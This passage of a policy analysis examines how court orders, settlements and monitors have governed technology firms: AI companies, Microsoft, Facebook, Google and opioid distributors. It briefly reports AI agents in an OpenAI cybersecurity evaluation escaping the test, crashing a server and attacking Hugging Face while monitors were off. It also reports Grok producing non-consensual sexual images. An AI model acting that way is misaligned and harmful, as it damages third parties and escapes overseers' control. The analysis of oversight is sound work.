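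These results are good, with some caveats. Meta cleared both targets in that table narrowly, and nearly a fifth of the ads still exceeded the 10 percent limit. Guidehouse also lacked detailed data for the reporting period, so it created a synthetic dataset to supplement its analysis. This let it test Meta's calculations but not the accuracy of the underlying records. The targets also concern only who sees an ad, so meeting them doesn't show whether more people found a home.

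A housing ad can be checked against its eligible audience, so a computer can score millions of ads without anyone judging each one. Chatbot replies about self-harm have no comparable standard. The states' 2026 youth-safety settlement with Meta also uses numbers, but for a much less clear-cut problem.

### Facial recognition at Rite Aid, accuracy claims at Pieces

The FTC took a blunter approach with Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the agency, the system produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow, search or accuse innocent customers. The errors were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods.

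The order that Rite Aid accepted in December 2023 barred it from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. This gives the Raines a precedent for their deletion request, although a shop's face-matching system is much cheaper to replace than a large language model.

If Rite Aid had returned to facial recognition after the ban, the order would have required it to test the system before use and regularly afterwards, including for accuracy, and to shut it down if it could not control the risks to customers. The order set no maximum rate of false matches. Rite Aid would have had to document its own testing and judgment, and the FTC could have challenged both.

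None of that happened, because Rite Aid went bankrupt a second time and closed its last stores in 2025. The ban was easy to check and presumably prevented some false accusations. We don't know whether the testing rules would have produced a fair system.

Texas's agreement with Pieces Technologies concerns what a company tells its customers about a model. Pieces sells software that summarizes patients' records, and it had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. (A hallucination is a statement that a model makes up.) Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

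Pieces agreed to either explain its figures or hire an auditor, and to tell hospitals about known harmful uses of its products. But it has to explain a figure only if it advertises one, so it could comply with that term by dropping the number from its marketing without improving the software.

An auditor would also struggle to verify such a claim. To be 95 percent confident that an error occurs less than once in 100,000 summaries, a reviewer would have to read about 300,000 of them and find no errors. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of work for someone with medical training. A drafter who wants a testable number for rare failures should first estimate how much work the test will take.

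### OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation was to keep control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have opposed the plan but let it proceed in return for a list of commitments.

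The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains almost nothing about what ChatGPT may or may not do. Most of its safety terms decide who has power inside OpenAI:

- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees safety in model development and deployment, with an effective right of approval.
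- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board, and within a year at least one more director must sit only on the nonprofit's.

In the only term about users, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The term sets no standard, and OpenAI could satisfy it with almost any safety work.

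The corporation must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI must also give notice before it changes the committee's authority or the control of the company. The memorandum does not provide for an outside safety auditor. It is a contract, so if OpenAI broke it, California would first have to sue in San Francisco and win a court order. Delaware's terms are similar, and Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists notice of major governance changes among them.

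The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. His testimony is some evidence against the claim Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen made to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by critics of the restructuring, quotes the testimony and points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. If the delays came before October 2025, they provide little evidence about the new terms.

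The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27 OpenAI staff linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on July 4. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on those evaluations.

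Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. Its authority covers model development, but part-time board members can act only on what employees tell them, and the critics found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. The power to halt a release is also of little use when the damage occurs during testing. The memorandum would have been stronger with a duty to report every escape from a test environment to the committee within, say, 24 hours.

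By September, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. This appointment is one of the few commitments that anyone can check from a list of directors.

California sued OpenAI over the incident in November. The parties to the memorandum had agreed that it would not affect other litigation, so it did not bar the suit.

### The FTC cancels its order against Rytr

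Rytr sold an AI writing service with a tool for generating customer reviews. In its 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool's likely only use was to deceive consumers, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled, and the order, dated December 16, 2024, banned it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose.

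The ban was very clear, since anyone could check Rytr's website to see whether the tool was still there. It was also narrow, since Rytr could apparently have kept a general writing assistant that wrote reviews on request, as long as it did not promote that use.

The FTC's order against Rytr lasted about a year. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its existing orders and try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC canceled the Rytr order on December 22, its first action under that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who had voted against the case in 2024, was chairman by then.

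The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives mainly legal reasons. The original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew of such use. It also acknowledged that the tool had a legitimate use, giving honest customers a first draft. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would also apply to makers of pencils and typewriters. That comparison goes too far, since nobody sells pencils specifically for writing customer reviews, but the missing evidence did weaken the case.

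Other AI orders are also easier to undo if they come from the FTC rather than a court. Under *Rufo*, a party that wants to change a court's decree has to show a judge that the facts or the law have changed significantly. The FTC can cancel its own order when it decides that the public interest requires it, and it applies no stricter standard than it did when it issued the order. Rytr agreed when the FTC cancelled the order against it, so nobody was left to defend the ban, and consumers who had benefited from it had no say. A plaintiff who wants a term to survive a change of government should therefore prefer a court's decree to an agency's order.

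### European orders against Grok

European courts have gone further than American ones by ordering an AI developer, without its agreement, to stop its model from producing particular output. Both orders below concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X.

In August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok generated a post telling an X user that Campact, a German campaign group, received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denies taking any state funds. On September 23, Hamburg's regional court banned xAI from making or spreading the claim (Landgericht Hamburg, 2025). Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on Grok's account, and that it did not matter that a machine had written them. xAI had a chance to show that the claim was true but offered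 nothing to support it.

The order reproduces the offending post, so there is little doubt about what it covers. German courts also extend such bans to statements with the same core meaning, which matters because a model rarely phrases an answer the same way twice. The order doesn't specify how xAI must comply or require it to report on compliance. heise online's *LG Hamburg* described a test soon afterwards in which Grok correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact. A single question asked on one morning is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer can correct a single false claim without much trouble.

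The Amsterdam case involved a much broader kind of output. In late December 2025, X let users edit photos with Grok, and many used it to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI added safeguards in January. Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, considered them inadequate and sued xAI and two companies that run X.

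The companies' lawyers "categorically" denied in a letter that Grok could still make such images. Days later, on March 9, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photo of a real man into a video of him undressing, without any check that he had consented. The companies replied that Grok had refused when they tried the same prompts. Both accounts could be true, since a model may refuse a request once and accept it another time. The judge nevertheless found enough doubt to act.

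The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) prohibits xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also bans child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. The X companies may not offer Grok on the platform while it violates the bans that apply to them. Each of the three companies must confirm in writing to Offlimits that it has complied and explain how. A company that fails owes Offlimits €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

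Like the Raines' demand for refusals that nobody can circumvent, the bans allow no failures. xAI had argued that it could not guarantee complete compliance. The judge answered that if the companies had made such images impossible, as they asserted, they would owe nothing. That is a fair reply to a company that overstated its case, but it doesn't make a perfect filter possible. The companies had also told the court that they did not test prompts involving minors, because the law forbids it, so by their own account they cannot fully test whether they comply.

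The order's geographic limit is also hard to apply, since Grok can't determine from a photo where someone lives. Offlimits (2026) concluded that xAI could no longer offer the function anywhere in the world. The ban legally protects only residents of the Netherlands, but blocking the function for everyone would be the simplest way to comply. It is unclear whether xAI has done so or has ever owed a penalty.

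*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. The court did move faster than the European Commission. The judge ruled five weeks after Offlimits applied, whereas the Commission opened its own investigation of X and Grok in January 2026 and had still not reached a decision in early December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called for stronger enforcement. A new EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that same week.

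## How well have long-running orders against technology companies worked?

Most terms about AI behavior are too new to judge, but courts and agencies have supervised other technology companies for much longer. Microsoft spent eight and a half years under a judgment that made it document part of Windows, and Facebook has been under FTC privacy orders since 2012. The 2025 judgment on Google's search engine is too recent to show whether its terms work, but it is an example of how a judge wrote terms for a market that generative AI was already changing.

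### Microsoft has to write a manual for its competitors

In 1998 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. The eventual settlement dealt partly with servers, the central computers that store an office's files and check its passwords. PCs and servers exchange messages using communications protocols, which are rules for the format, order and timing of each message. Microsoft's servers followed the rules that Windows PCs used, but competitors didn't know all of those rules, so their servers could work less well with Windows PCs.

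The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002), a consent judgment, required Microsoft to make its protocols available to other companies on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A protocol license is of little use without good documentation, but the judgment did not specify how good the protocol documentation had to be. It did set a standard for a different set of Windows interfaces, defining their documentation as all the information a person of ordinary skill would need to use them effectively.

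The judgment also created a Technical Committee of three experts in software design and programming. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case* lists Harry Saal, Franklin Fite Jr. and Edward Stritter as the nominees. Unless both sides agreed otherwise, members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the year before serving, and could not do so for two years afterwards.

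Microsoft paid for the committee's permanent office on its campus. The committee's members could study the source code, interview employees, copy documents and, with the plaintiffs' approval, hire staff. They reported to the plaintiffs every six months. California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI gives no outside expert anything comparable.

But the committee's work was confidential. Members could not make public statements or testify, and nobody could use their findings as evidence in an enforcement proceeding. The plaintiffs could have built a case using their own right to inspect source code and question employees, but they would have had to prove everything again. The secrecy probably made Microsoft's engineers more candid but also made the committee's reports less threatening to the company.

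### Why the manual took so long

Microsoft fell behind schedule early on and planned to release the documents in a format that readers could not annotate and could open only in its own Internet Explorer browser, according to IT World Canada's *MS Antitrust*. In another report to the court, quoted in CRN's *U.S., Massachusetts Increase Pressure On Microsoft To Open Up Technical Info*, the government wrote that the documentation "needs substantial revision".

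The Technical Committee's engineers tested the documents by trying to build working software from them, and reported a problem to Microsoft whenever something was missing or wrong. In February 2006 the committee decided that 71 open problems were serious enough for a new 60-day deadline. Microsoft sent proposed fixes for 58 of them, but only five of those fixes fully solved the problem, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006).

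Microsoft then added senior engineers and more quality checks. About 35 percent of the next 17 fixes worked, and about 66 percent of the 37 after that. The list of problems still grew because the committee kept finding new ones. On May 8, 2006, it had 501, including those that Microsoft had found itself.

Microsoft had also offered licensees the source code of its server software at no extra cost. The plaintiffs welcomed this, but a competitor would still have had to work out the rules from the code.

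Robert Muglia, the senior vice president Microsoft put in charge, concluded that fixing the documents one fault at a time was unlikely to produce a satisfactory manual in the foreseeable future, so Microsoft would rewrite large parts of them. This time the two sides would first agree on a specification for the new documents, then on a schedule, and test each document when it was done. They could build on a specification Microsoft had already agreed with the European Commission's monitor. The committee had reviewed two sample documents written to that specification and found them far better.

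Microsoft's task was difficult partly because the software was old, and many of the engineers who had written it had moved to other work or left the company. By May 2006 more than 210 people were working on the documents, about eight for each of the 26 companies that had bought a license. Microsoft also began to write documentation as part of developing new Windows versions, which probably helped future documentation more than any single correction did.

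The plaintiffs obtained some useful concessions along with the rewrite. Licensees would owe no royalties until the plaintiffs considered the documents for the protocols they licensed substantially complete, so poor work now cost Microsoft revenue, though the amount was small for a company its size. Muglia would stay in charge until the project ended and answer the judge's questions in person. Microsoft also agreed to two more years of supervision.

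The judgment was supposed to last five years. Most of the federal terms expired in November 2007, but the parties extended the protocol terms to November 2009 and then to May 2011. According to a joint status report from April 2011, three weeks before the end, the committee and Microsoft were still working through known problems in the documents.

The plaintiffs said in 2006 that they weren't accusing Microsoft of willful and systematic violations. If they were right, a rich company with thousands of good programmers, a clear legal duty and experts on site can still take most of a decade to produce an acceptable technical product. An AI developer acting in good faith could similarly fail to meet a duty to document its safety testing.

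### What Microsoft's case shows about quality

The order eventually worked, judging only by the documents on how Windows behaved. Microsoft put them online for free in 2008, and competitors could use them instead of guessing.

It is much less clear that the order restored competition. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) credited the department's case with letting the market operate in a "fair and open manner". *US anti-trust oversight of Microsoft ends Thursday* (2011) reported the department's statement that Microsoft no longer dominated the computer industry as it had in 1998. That was true, but by then people were using search engines, web applications and smartphones, and most of that change had little to do with server protocols.

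The European Commission also deserves some of the credit for the manual. It had its own order against Microsoft covering overlapping technology, and in July 2006 it fined the company €280.5 million for supplying incomplete information. The American plaintiffs had never obtained a similar penalty over the documents. Because both authorities were pressing for better documents at the same time, nobody can say how well the American order would have worked alone.

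Even so, the case shows a practical way to order something whose quality is hard to define. The committee gave the documents to engineers and counted how often they got stuck. A better adjective in the 2002 text, such as "complete" or "accurate", would have started an argument over what it meant. A drafter could similarly have an outside team try to repeat an AI developer's safety tests from the written procedure and see whether it gets similar results. This would expose a test report that was too vague to check, though it would not prove that the model was safe.

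### Facebook's privacy program passes its assessments

The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook, now Meta, settled charges that the company had told users they could keep information private and then let others see it. The order banned such misstatements and required Facebook to get users' consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed. It also required a "comprehensive privacy program" for the next 20 years.

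The program required Facebook to follow a set of procedures. Facebook had to put particular employees in charge, identify risks to privacy, adopt reasonable controls against them, and test those controls regularly. Every two years an independent professional had to assess the program and certify that it was working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. The order set no limit on how many apps could misuse data or how long Facebook could take to stop one.

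Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, and PwC's review relied heavily on Facebook. Management asserted in writing that it had a suitable program under Facebook-specific criteria that it attached, and PwC gave an opinion on that assertion. PwC inspected records and tested controls, but it tested the controls Facebook had listed, so it could miss a serious risk that was not on the list.

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, criticized a general weakness of FTC orders. People call the reviews audits, but the orders require assessments, and an assessor can base its conclusions on what company management attests. The FTC later accepted much of this criticism in practice by changing the wording of its orders.

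The Cambridge Analytica case is the obvious test of the 2012 order. A personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the people who took it and their friends, as many as 87 million users in all. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained the data and used it to target advertising. Facebook learned of the transfer by December 2015 and asked those involved to delete the data. Most users heard nothing until a whistleblower went public in March 2018.

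PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 covered the time when Facebook found out, but it still concluded that the privacy controls were working effectively enough. The New York Times reported in 2018 that PwC's first assessment, in 2013, had already found little evidence that Facebook checked whether certain business partners followed its data policies. That finding was blacked out in the published version.

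The quiz gathered most of its data before 2015, while Facebook still let apps collect information about a user's friends, so blaming a single assessment for the whole scandal would be unfair. The greater failure was that Facebook could pass its assessments while giving thousands of developers access to data it could not track. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had not screened developers properly before giving them access, and that it had enforced its rules less strictly against developers who were worth more to it financially.

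### What the FTC changed in 2019

Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion and accept a much more detailed order, which took effect in April 2020. It kept the privacy program and added several checks:

- The assessor must gather its own evidence and cannot rely primarily on management's statements. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.
- Facebook must review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch and keep a record of the review.
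- It must report incidents affecting 500 or more users to the FTC, normally within 30 days.
- A committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must personally certify compliance.
- Facebook must cut off app developers who fail to certify that they follow its data rules, and cannot use phone numbers collected for account security to target ads.

The last item requires a feature that an engineer can check directly in the advertising system. The 500-user rule is also fairly precise, although Facebook still has to notice the incident. Most of the other terms strengthen the old process duty. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left the company's financial incentives to collect data almost unchanged.

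The new assessor was harder to satisfy and found several gaps and weaknesses. The FTC cited these findings in 2023 when it accused Meta of breaking the order and proposed to stop it from earning money from minors' data. Meta disputed the charges and went to court to block the proceeding. The findings are modest evidence that the change in wording mattered, since an assessor required to look at the underlying evidence reported problems the FTC could act on.

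Meta said in early 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019. The amount suggests that the order changed how the company works, but it doesn't show whether users' data is safer. That would require measuring a result, such as how often apps obtain data they shouldn't have, before and after the order.

### New Mexico's $25 billion judgment

Much of what the public knows about Facebook's conduct in these years comes from a lawsuit New Mexico filed in 2021 over what the company had told users about privacy, hate speech and misinformation. In September 2026 a jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading. On October 21, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion.

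The judge found that after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook promised to investigate apps thoroughly, knowing that it could not. Facebook had kept poor records and had not vetted developers when it gave them access, according to *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026). The judge called the investigation that followed "willfully ineffective". Facebook had also promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified them about only two apps out of thousands, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026).

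These findings suggest that the 2012 order worked poorly. Recording who has users' data and checking the people who receive it are among the first things a comprehensive privacy program should do. When Facebook promised the investigation, the order had required it to run such a program for more than five years.

The size of the penalty is more doubtful. The jury multiplied the misleading statements by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen them to get almost 43.9 million violations. That is an average of 1.7 million per statement, more than the state's 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020. At the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, Meta would have owed about $219.5 billion. Mathew cut the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

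Meta says it will appeal and expects to win. It argues that New Mexico never showed that anyone in the state saw, believed or was harmed by the statements, and that such a large penalty would be unconstitutional. Several law professors told Reuters that the count is open to attack (Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). One, Eric Goldman, asked how many times the same company can dupe a single person. That seems a good question, although a company that repeats a false promise for years surely deserves a larger penalty than one that makes it once.

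New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years. In the meantime, interest on the penalty runs at 15 percent a year, or about $10.3 million a day. Meta's accounts show that it has set aside an undisclosed amount for the penalty (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*).

The judgment makes Meta pay a very large sum for past statements but does not yet require any change to Facebook. New Mexico also wants an independent monitor, and Mathew postponed that decision until the parties had filed more arguments. The payment may deter other companies from making promises they can't keep. A developer that advertises a safeguard has the same reason to make sure it works, or to advertise less.

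### Google's search judgment arrives with generative AI

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Google had paid Apple, phone makers and others to make it their default search engine, spending more than $26 billion in 2021 alone. The Justice Department and the states then asked Mehta to break up part of the company and open its data to competitors.

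Mehta's September 2025 opinion gave them some of this:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sell the Chrome browser | Refused |
| Sell the Android operating system if other remedies fail | Refused |
| End all payments for default placement | Refused, but no exclusive deals |
| Share search data with competitors | Adopted in a narrower form |
| Supply competitors with search results | Adopted with limits |
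| Show users a screen to choose their search engine | Refused |
| Create a technical committee | Adopted |

The growth of generative AI made Mehta more cautious about drastic remedies, because new competitors might weaken Google's position anyway. At the 2023 trial, nobody had treated chatbots as an immediate threat to Google Search. By the 2025 remedies hearing, millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine, and investors were putting billions of dollars into the companies developing them. But Mehta also worried that Google could use the same kind of contracts to dominate AI, so he extended the ban on exclusive deals to its Gemini app.

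He wrote that predicting the market required him to look into the future, which was "not exactly a judge's forte". His final judgment in December 2025, which runs for six years, dealt with some of the uncertainty by limiting default contracts to one year, so that competitors get a regular chance to bid.

The technical committee will help the plaintiffs and the court carry out the data-sharing terms. Its members need expertise in fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence, and data security. They will advise on who can safely receive Google's data and how to protect the privacy of people whose searches are in it. Mehta could therefore order data sharing without settling every technical detail himself. The Microsoft case suggests that this approach is sensible, but that working out the details could take years.

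Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing terms during the appeal. The Justice Department filed its own appeal in February. The contract terms are much easier to comply with and check than the data-sharing terms, because a lawyer can read an agreement and see whether it is exclusive or lasts more than a year. For the data-sharing terms, someone has to decide whether the data Google hands over is complete enough to be useful. Microsoft's committee spent a long time on a similar question.

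### Which terms changed conduct

Microsoft's order and Facebook's first one differed most clearly in how outsiders checked compliance. Microsoft's committee tried to use the product that the company had to supply, while Facebook's assessor checked whether the company's listed controls were in operation. When the committee's engineers got stuck, Microsoft could hardly reply that it had followed its procedures. Facebook could pass its assessment by following its procedures and still not know where its users' data had gone.

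The consequences of failure also differed. Under the 2006 arrangement, Microsoft lost royalties and faced longer supervision while its documents were inadequate, and the plaintiffs did not have to prove a violation first. Facebook received passing assessments for years, then a $5 billion penalty long after the data had left its control. Small, early penalties seem better suited to a technical problem that engineers can still fix, although a company as rich as Meta might just pay them.

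It also helped to change how the companies built new products. Microsoft's engineers began to document protocols as they wrote them, and Facebook had to review privacy risks before each launch. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a duty to test a model before release, with an outsider who can repeat some of the tests. The auditor in the states' 2026 settlement with Meta will be more useful if it can do similar testing than if it mainly reviews the company's reports.

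These conclusions rest on thin evidence. Google's case can't yet support any of them, which leaves only Facebook and Microsoft, and the European Commission was also putting pressure on Microsoft. Facebook's failure is famous because a whistleblower exposed it, while an order that quietly prevented a scandal would attract little attention. Microsoft's committee also had an easier job than a monitor of chatbots would have, because whether a server connects to a Windows PC is a question with a clear yes-or-no answer.

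## What happened when opioid settlements told companies which orders to refuse?

McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) are the three largest drug distributors in the United States. They buy medicines from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies. Since July 2022, a court-backed settlement with nearly every state has set rules for when they must refuse a pharmacy's order for controlled substances, the drugs that federal law restricts because people may misuse them.

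The states and thousands of local governments had accused the distributors of flooding the country with opioid painkillers. Federal law already required distributors to report suspicious orders, but this general duty had not worked well. In 2008 McKesson settled federal claims that it had failed to report such orders, and in 2017 it agreed to pay $150 million over further failures. A complaint by the Ohio Attorney General (2018) lists 12 McKesson distribution centers that lacked effective controls against diversion, the movement of medicines into illegal use.

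The 2021 settlement committed the three companies to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years and to follow detailed rules of conduct for 10 years. State courts entered the settlement as their own judgments, as in the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2022).

### What the distributors have to do

The rules of conduct, *Injunctive Relief* (2022), fill 54 pages. The most important ones concern thresholds. A threshold is the largest amount of a drug, or a family of related drugs, that a pharmacy may buy from one distributor in a given period. The settlement leaves the amounts to each distributor, which calculates them with statistical models based on the pharmacy's size, its past orders and the orders of other pharmacies in the region. If a distributor blocks an order for exceeding a threshold, it must report the order to any state that wants such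 reports.

Distributors must also watch each pharmacy for red flags, including:

- a high share of commonly misused drugs compared with ordinary medicines
- orders for controlled substances that grow much faster than its other orders
- many patients who live far away or pay cash
- five or fewer prescribers who account for more than half of its prescriptions for the most misused drugs
- a cutoff by another distributor

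The companies choose the exact measures for most of these. A pharmacy that can't explain red flags may lose access to all controlled substances.

Sales staff have no say over thresholds, and the company's decision to cut off a customer can't lower their pay. This is sensible, since a salesperson on commission has a reason to want a higher threshold.

More controversially, distributors are not allowed to tell a pharmacy what its thresholds are, explain how they calculate them, or warn it that it is close to one. Krista Tongring, a former lawyer at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), defended the secrecy to Swetlitz (2023), in *Secret limits to stop ‘suspicious’ Xanax and Adderall orders*, saying it stops pharmacies from changing their ordering patterns to get around the limits.

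The settlement requires distributors to calculate thresholds in a specified way, which is a process duty, and to block and report certain orders, which is a prescribed feature. It sets no performance standard, such as a limit on how many legitimate orders a distributor may block.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a pharmacy has a monthly threshold of 5,000 tablets of buprenorphine, a medicine that treats opioid addiction. It has already bought 4,700 this month, and it now orders 500 more. At Cardinal, whose procedures Lindahl and Watson (2024) presented to California's pharmacy board in *Cardinal Health’s Controlled Substance Monitoring Program (CSMP) Overview*, the order would go roughly like this:

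1. The computer adds the order to the month's total and gets 5,200, which is over the threshold.
2. It holds the order and cancels it, apparently including the 300 tablets that would have fit.
3. Cardinal reports a suspicious order to the authorities. Under the settlement, the report to a state must give specific reasons, so "order is of unusual size" is not enough.
4. Cardinal's staff review the pharmacy and decide whether to investigate further. If they suspect diversion, they stop all its controlled substances.
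5. The pharmacy can request a higher threshold. It has to explain why and provide dispensing records, and Cardinal may send someone to visit. Cardinal can't suggest how much to ask for.

If the pharmacy doesn't get an increase, it has to wait for its monthly total to reset, on a date Cardinal doesn't disclose. Other medicines it ordered may still arrive. AmerisourceBergen's *Injunctive Relief*, a list of answers for customers, says the company cancels only the flagged lines of an order and ships the rest.

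Cardinal told the board that a report does not mean Cardinal suspects diversion. A state may therefore receive a "suspicious order" report about a pharmacy that has only taken on new patients.

The settlement seems to allow more discretion than Cardinal uses. It provides for a review of orders that a distributor shipped even though they exceeded a threshold, which suggests that some such shipments are acceptable. But an employee would have to justify each of these shipments, while a computer can cancel an order without any staff time. A company that faces this choice thousands of times a month will probably automate the refusals.

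Automatic refusals add up quickly. Suppose a distributor sets each threshold so generously that a law-abiding pharmacy stays under it in 99 months out of 100. If the pharmacy buys 20 families of controlled drugs, and its orders for each vary independently, the chance that it hits at least one threshold in a month is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Over a year the chance is about 91 percent. (These figures are invented, since the real ones are secret.)

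### The clearinghouse and the monitor

A pharmacy that reaches its limit at one distributor can try another, and neither company sees what the other has sold. The settlement therefore calls for a clearinghouse, an outside data service that would combine the distributors' sales records and show each distributor a pharmacy's total purchases without revealing which competitor made the sales. The three companies agreed to contribute $39 million over ten years. In a later phase, the clearinghouse could set the limits itself, although each company may opt out of that.

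In a 2022 letter to customers, AmerisourceBergen and the other two distributors said they expected the clearinghouse to be running about a year after the settlement took effect. McKesson's undated notice, *Controlled Substance Monitoring Program (CSMP)*, describes the clearinghouse in the future tense. It is unclear how much of the clearinghouse works today.

The distributors also pay for an independent monitor, who serves for five years on a budget that normally can't exceed $3 million a year. The monitor reads samples of pharmacy files. One review covers customers that asked for higher thresholds, and another covers orders that a distributor shipped despite a threshold. No review measures how many blocked orders were legitimate, so the monitor will more easily notice a distributor that ships too much than one that refuses too much.

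The monitor's reports go to the distributor concerned and to a committee of state attorneys general. The settlement doesn't require anyone to publish them, so they haven't helped outsiders judge its effects.

Enforcement is slow by design. Before suing over a suspected violation, a state must, except in an emergency, send the company a notice, wait for a reply, meet with the company and let the monitor work out a plan to fix the problem. This can take about five months. The rules of conduct set no fines.

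### What pharmacists and patients reported

Complaints began within months. Richard Glotzer, a pharmacist in Millwood, New York, told Swetlitz that Cardinal had sent him about 3,700 pills for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in January 2023 and only 100 in February, because he had hit his threshold. In Salt Lake City, Benjamin Jolley reached his limit for fentanyl lozenges. Cardinal then reviewed his pharmacy and stopped shipping him any controlled substances. He had to turn away hundreds of patients with ADHD, cancer pain and other conditions.

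Matt Weisser, a pharmacist near Seattle, sometimes bought double-strength pain pills for his patients to cut in half. This works only if the limit on his orders is based on the number of pills rather than the amount of drug. Weisser is honest and found this workaround without knowing his limit, so keeping limits secret may not do much to stop dishonest pharmacists.

Distributors had used thresholds before the settlement, but more flexibly. According to NCJA's *Patients find it hard to get drugs under opioid settlement*, a summary of New York Times reporting, pharmacists could explain a surge in demand and receive supplies beyond their limit. After the settlement, drug shipments stopped without notice. The Times found that distributors had canceled tens of thousands of orders.

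The most worrying reports concern buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction. People with the addiction who take medicines like it are less than half as likely to die as those who don't, and even a short break in treatment is dangerous. Varisco, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access*, interviewed 46 pharmacists in Texas, California and West Virginia. One described a pharmacy next door to an addiction clinic that hit its limit two weeks before the period ended. Another pharmacist, in Texas, sometimes limited prescriptions for out-of-town patients to keep enough for regular customers. Some pharmacists had waited four weeks or more before they could buy controlled substances again.

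These interviews show how the thresholds can harm patients but not how often they do. *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment* reports that 27.5 percent of surveyed patients had trouble filling a buprenorphine prescription and 31.9 percent had missed doses because of a problem at the pharmacy. Patients reported these problems themselves, and most would have no way of knowing whether a distributor's threshold caused them.

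### How much of this did the settlement cause?

The effect of the thresholds is hardest to isolate for ADHD drugs. The United States had a shortage of Adderall from 2022, and the DEA separately limits how much of such drugs manufacturers may produce each year. Wosinska argues in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* that the Food and Drug Administration should take over those quotas. A patient who couldn't find Adderall in 2023 may have been affected by the shortage, a quota, a threshold or all three. Glotzer's experience is clearer evidence of a threshold's effect, because Cardinal refused his orders even for drugs it had in stock.

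The DEA sets production quotas for Schedule II drugs, such as Adderall and oxycodone. Buprenorphine and Xanax are in less tightly controlled schedules, so quotas are a poor explanation for trouble with them.

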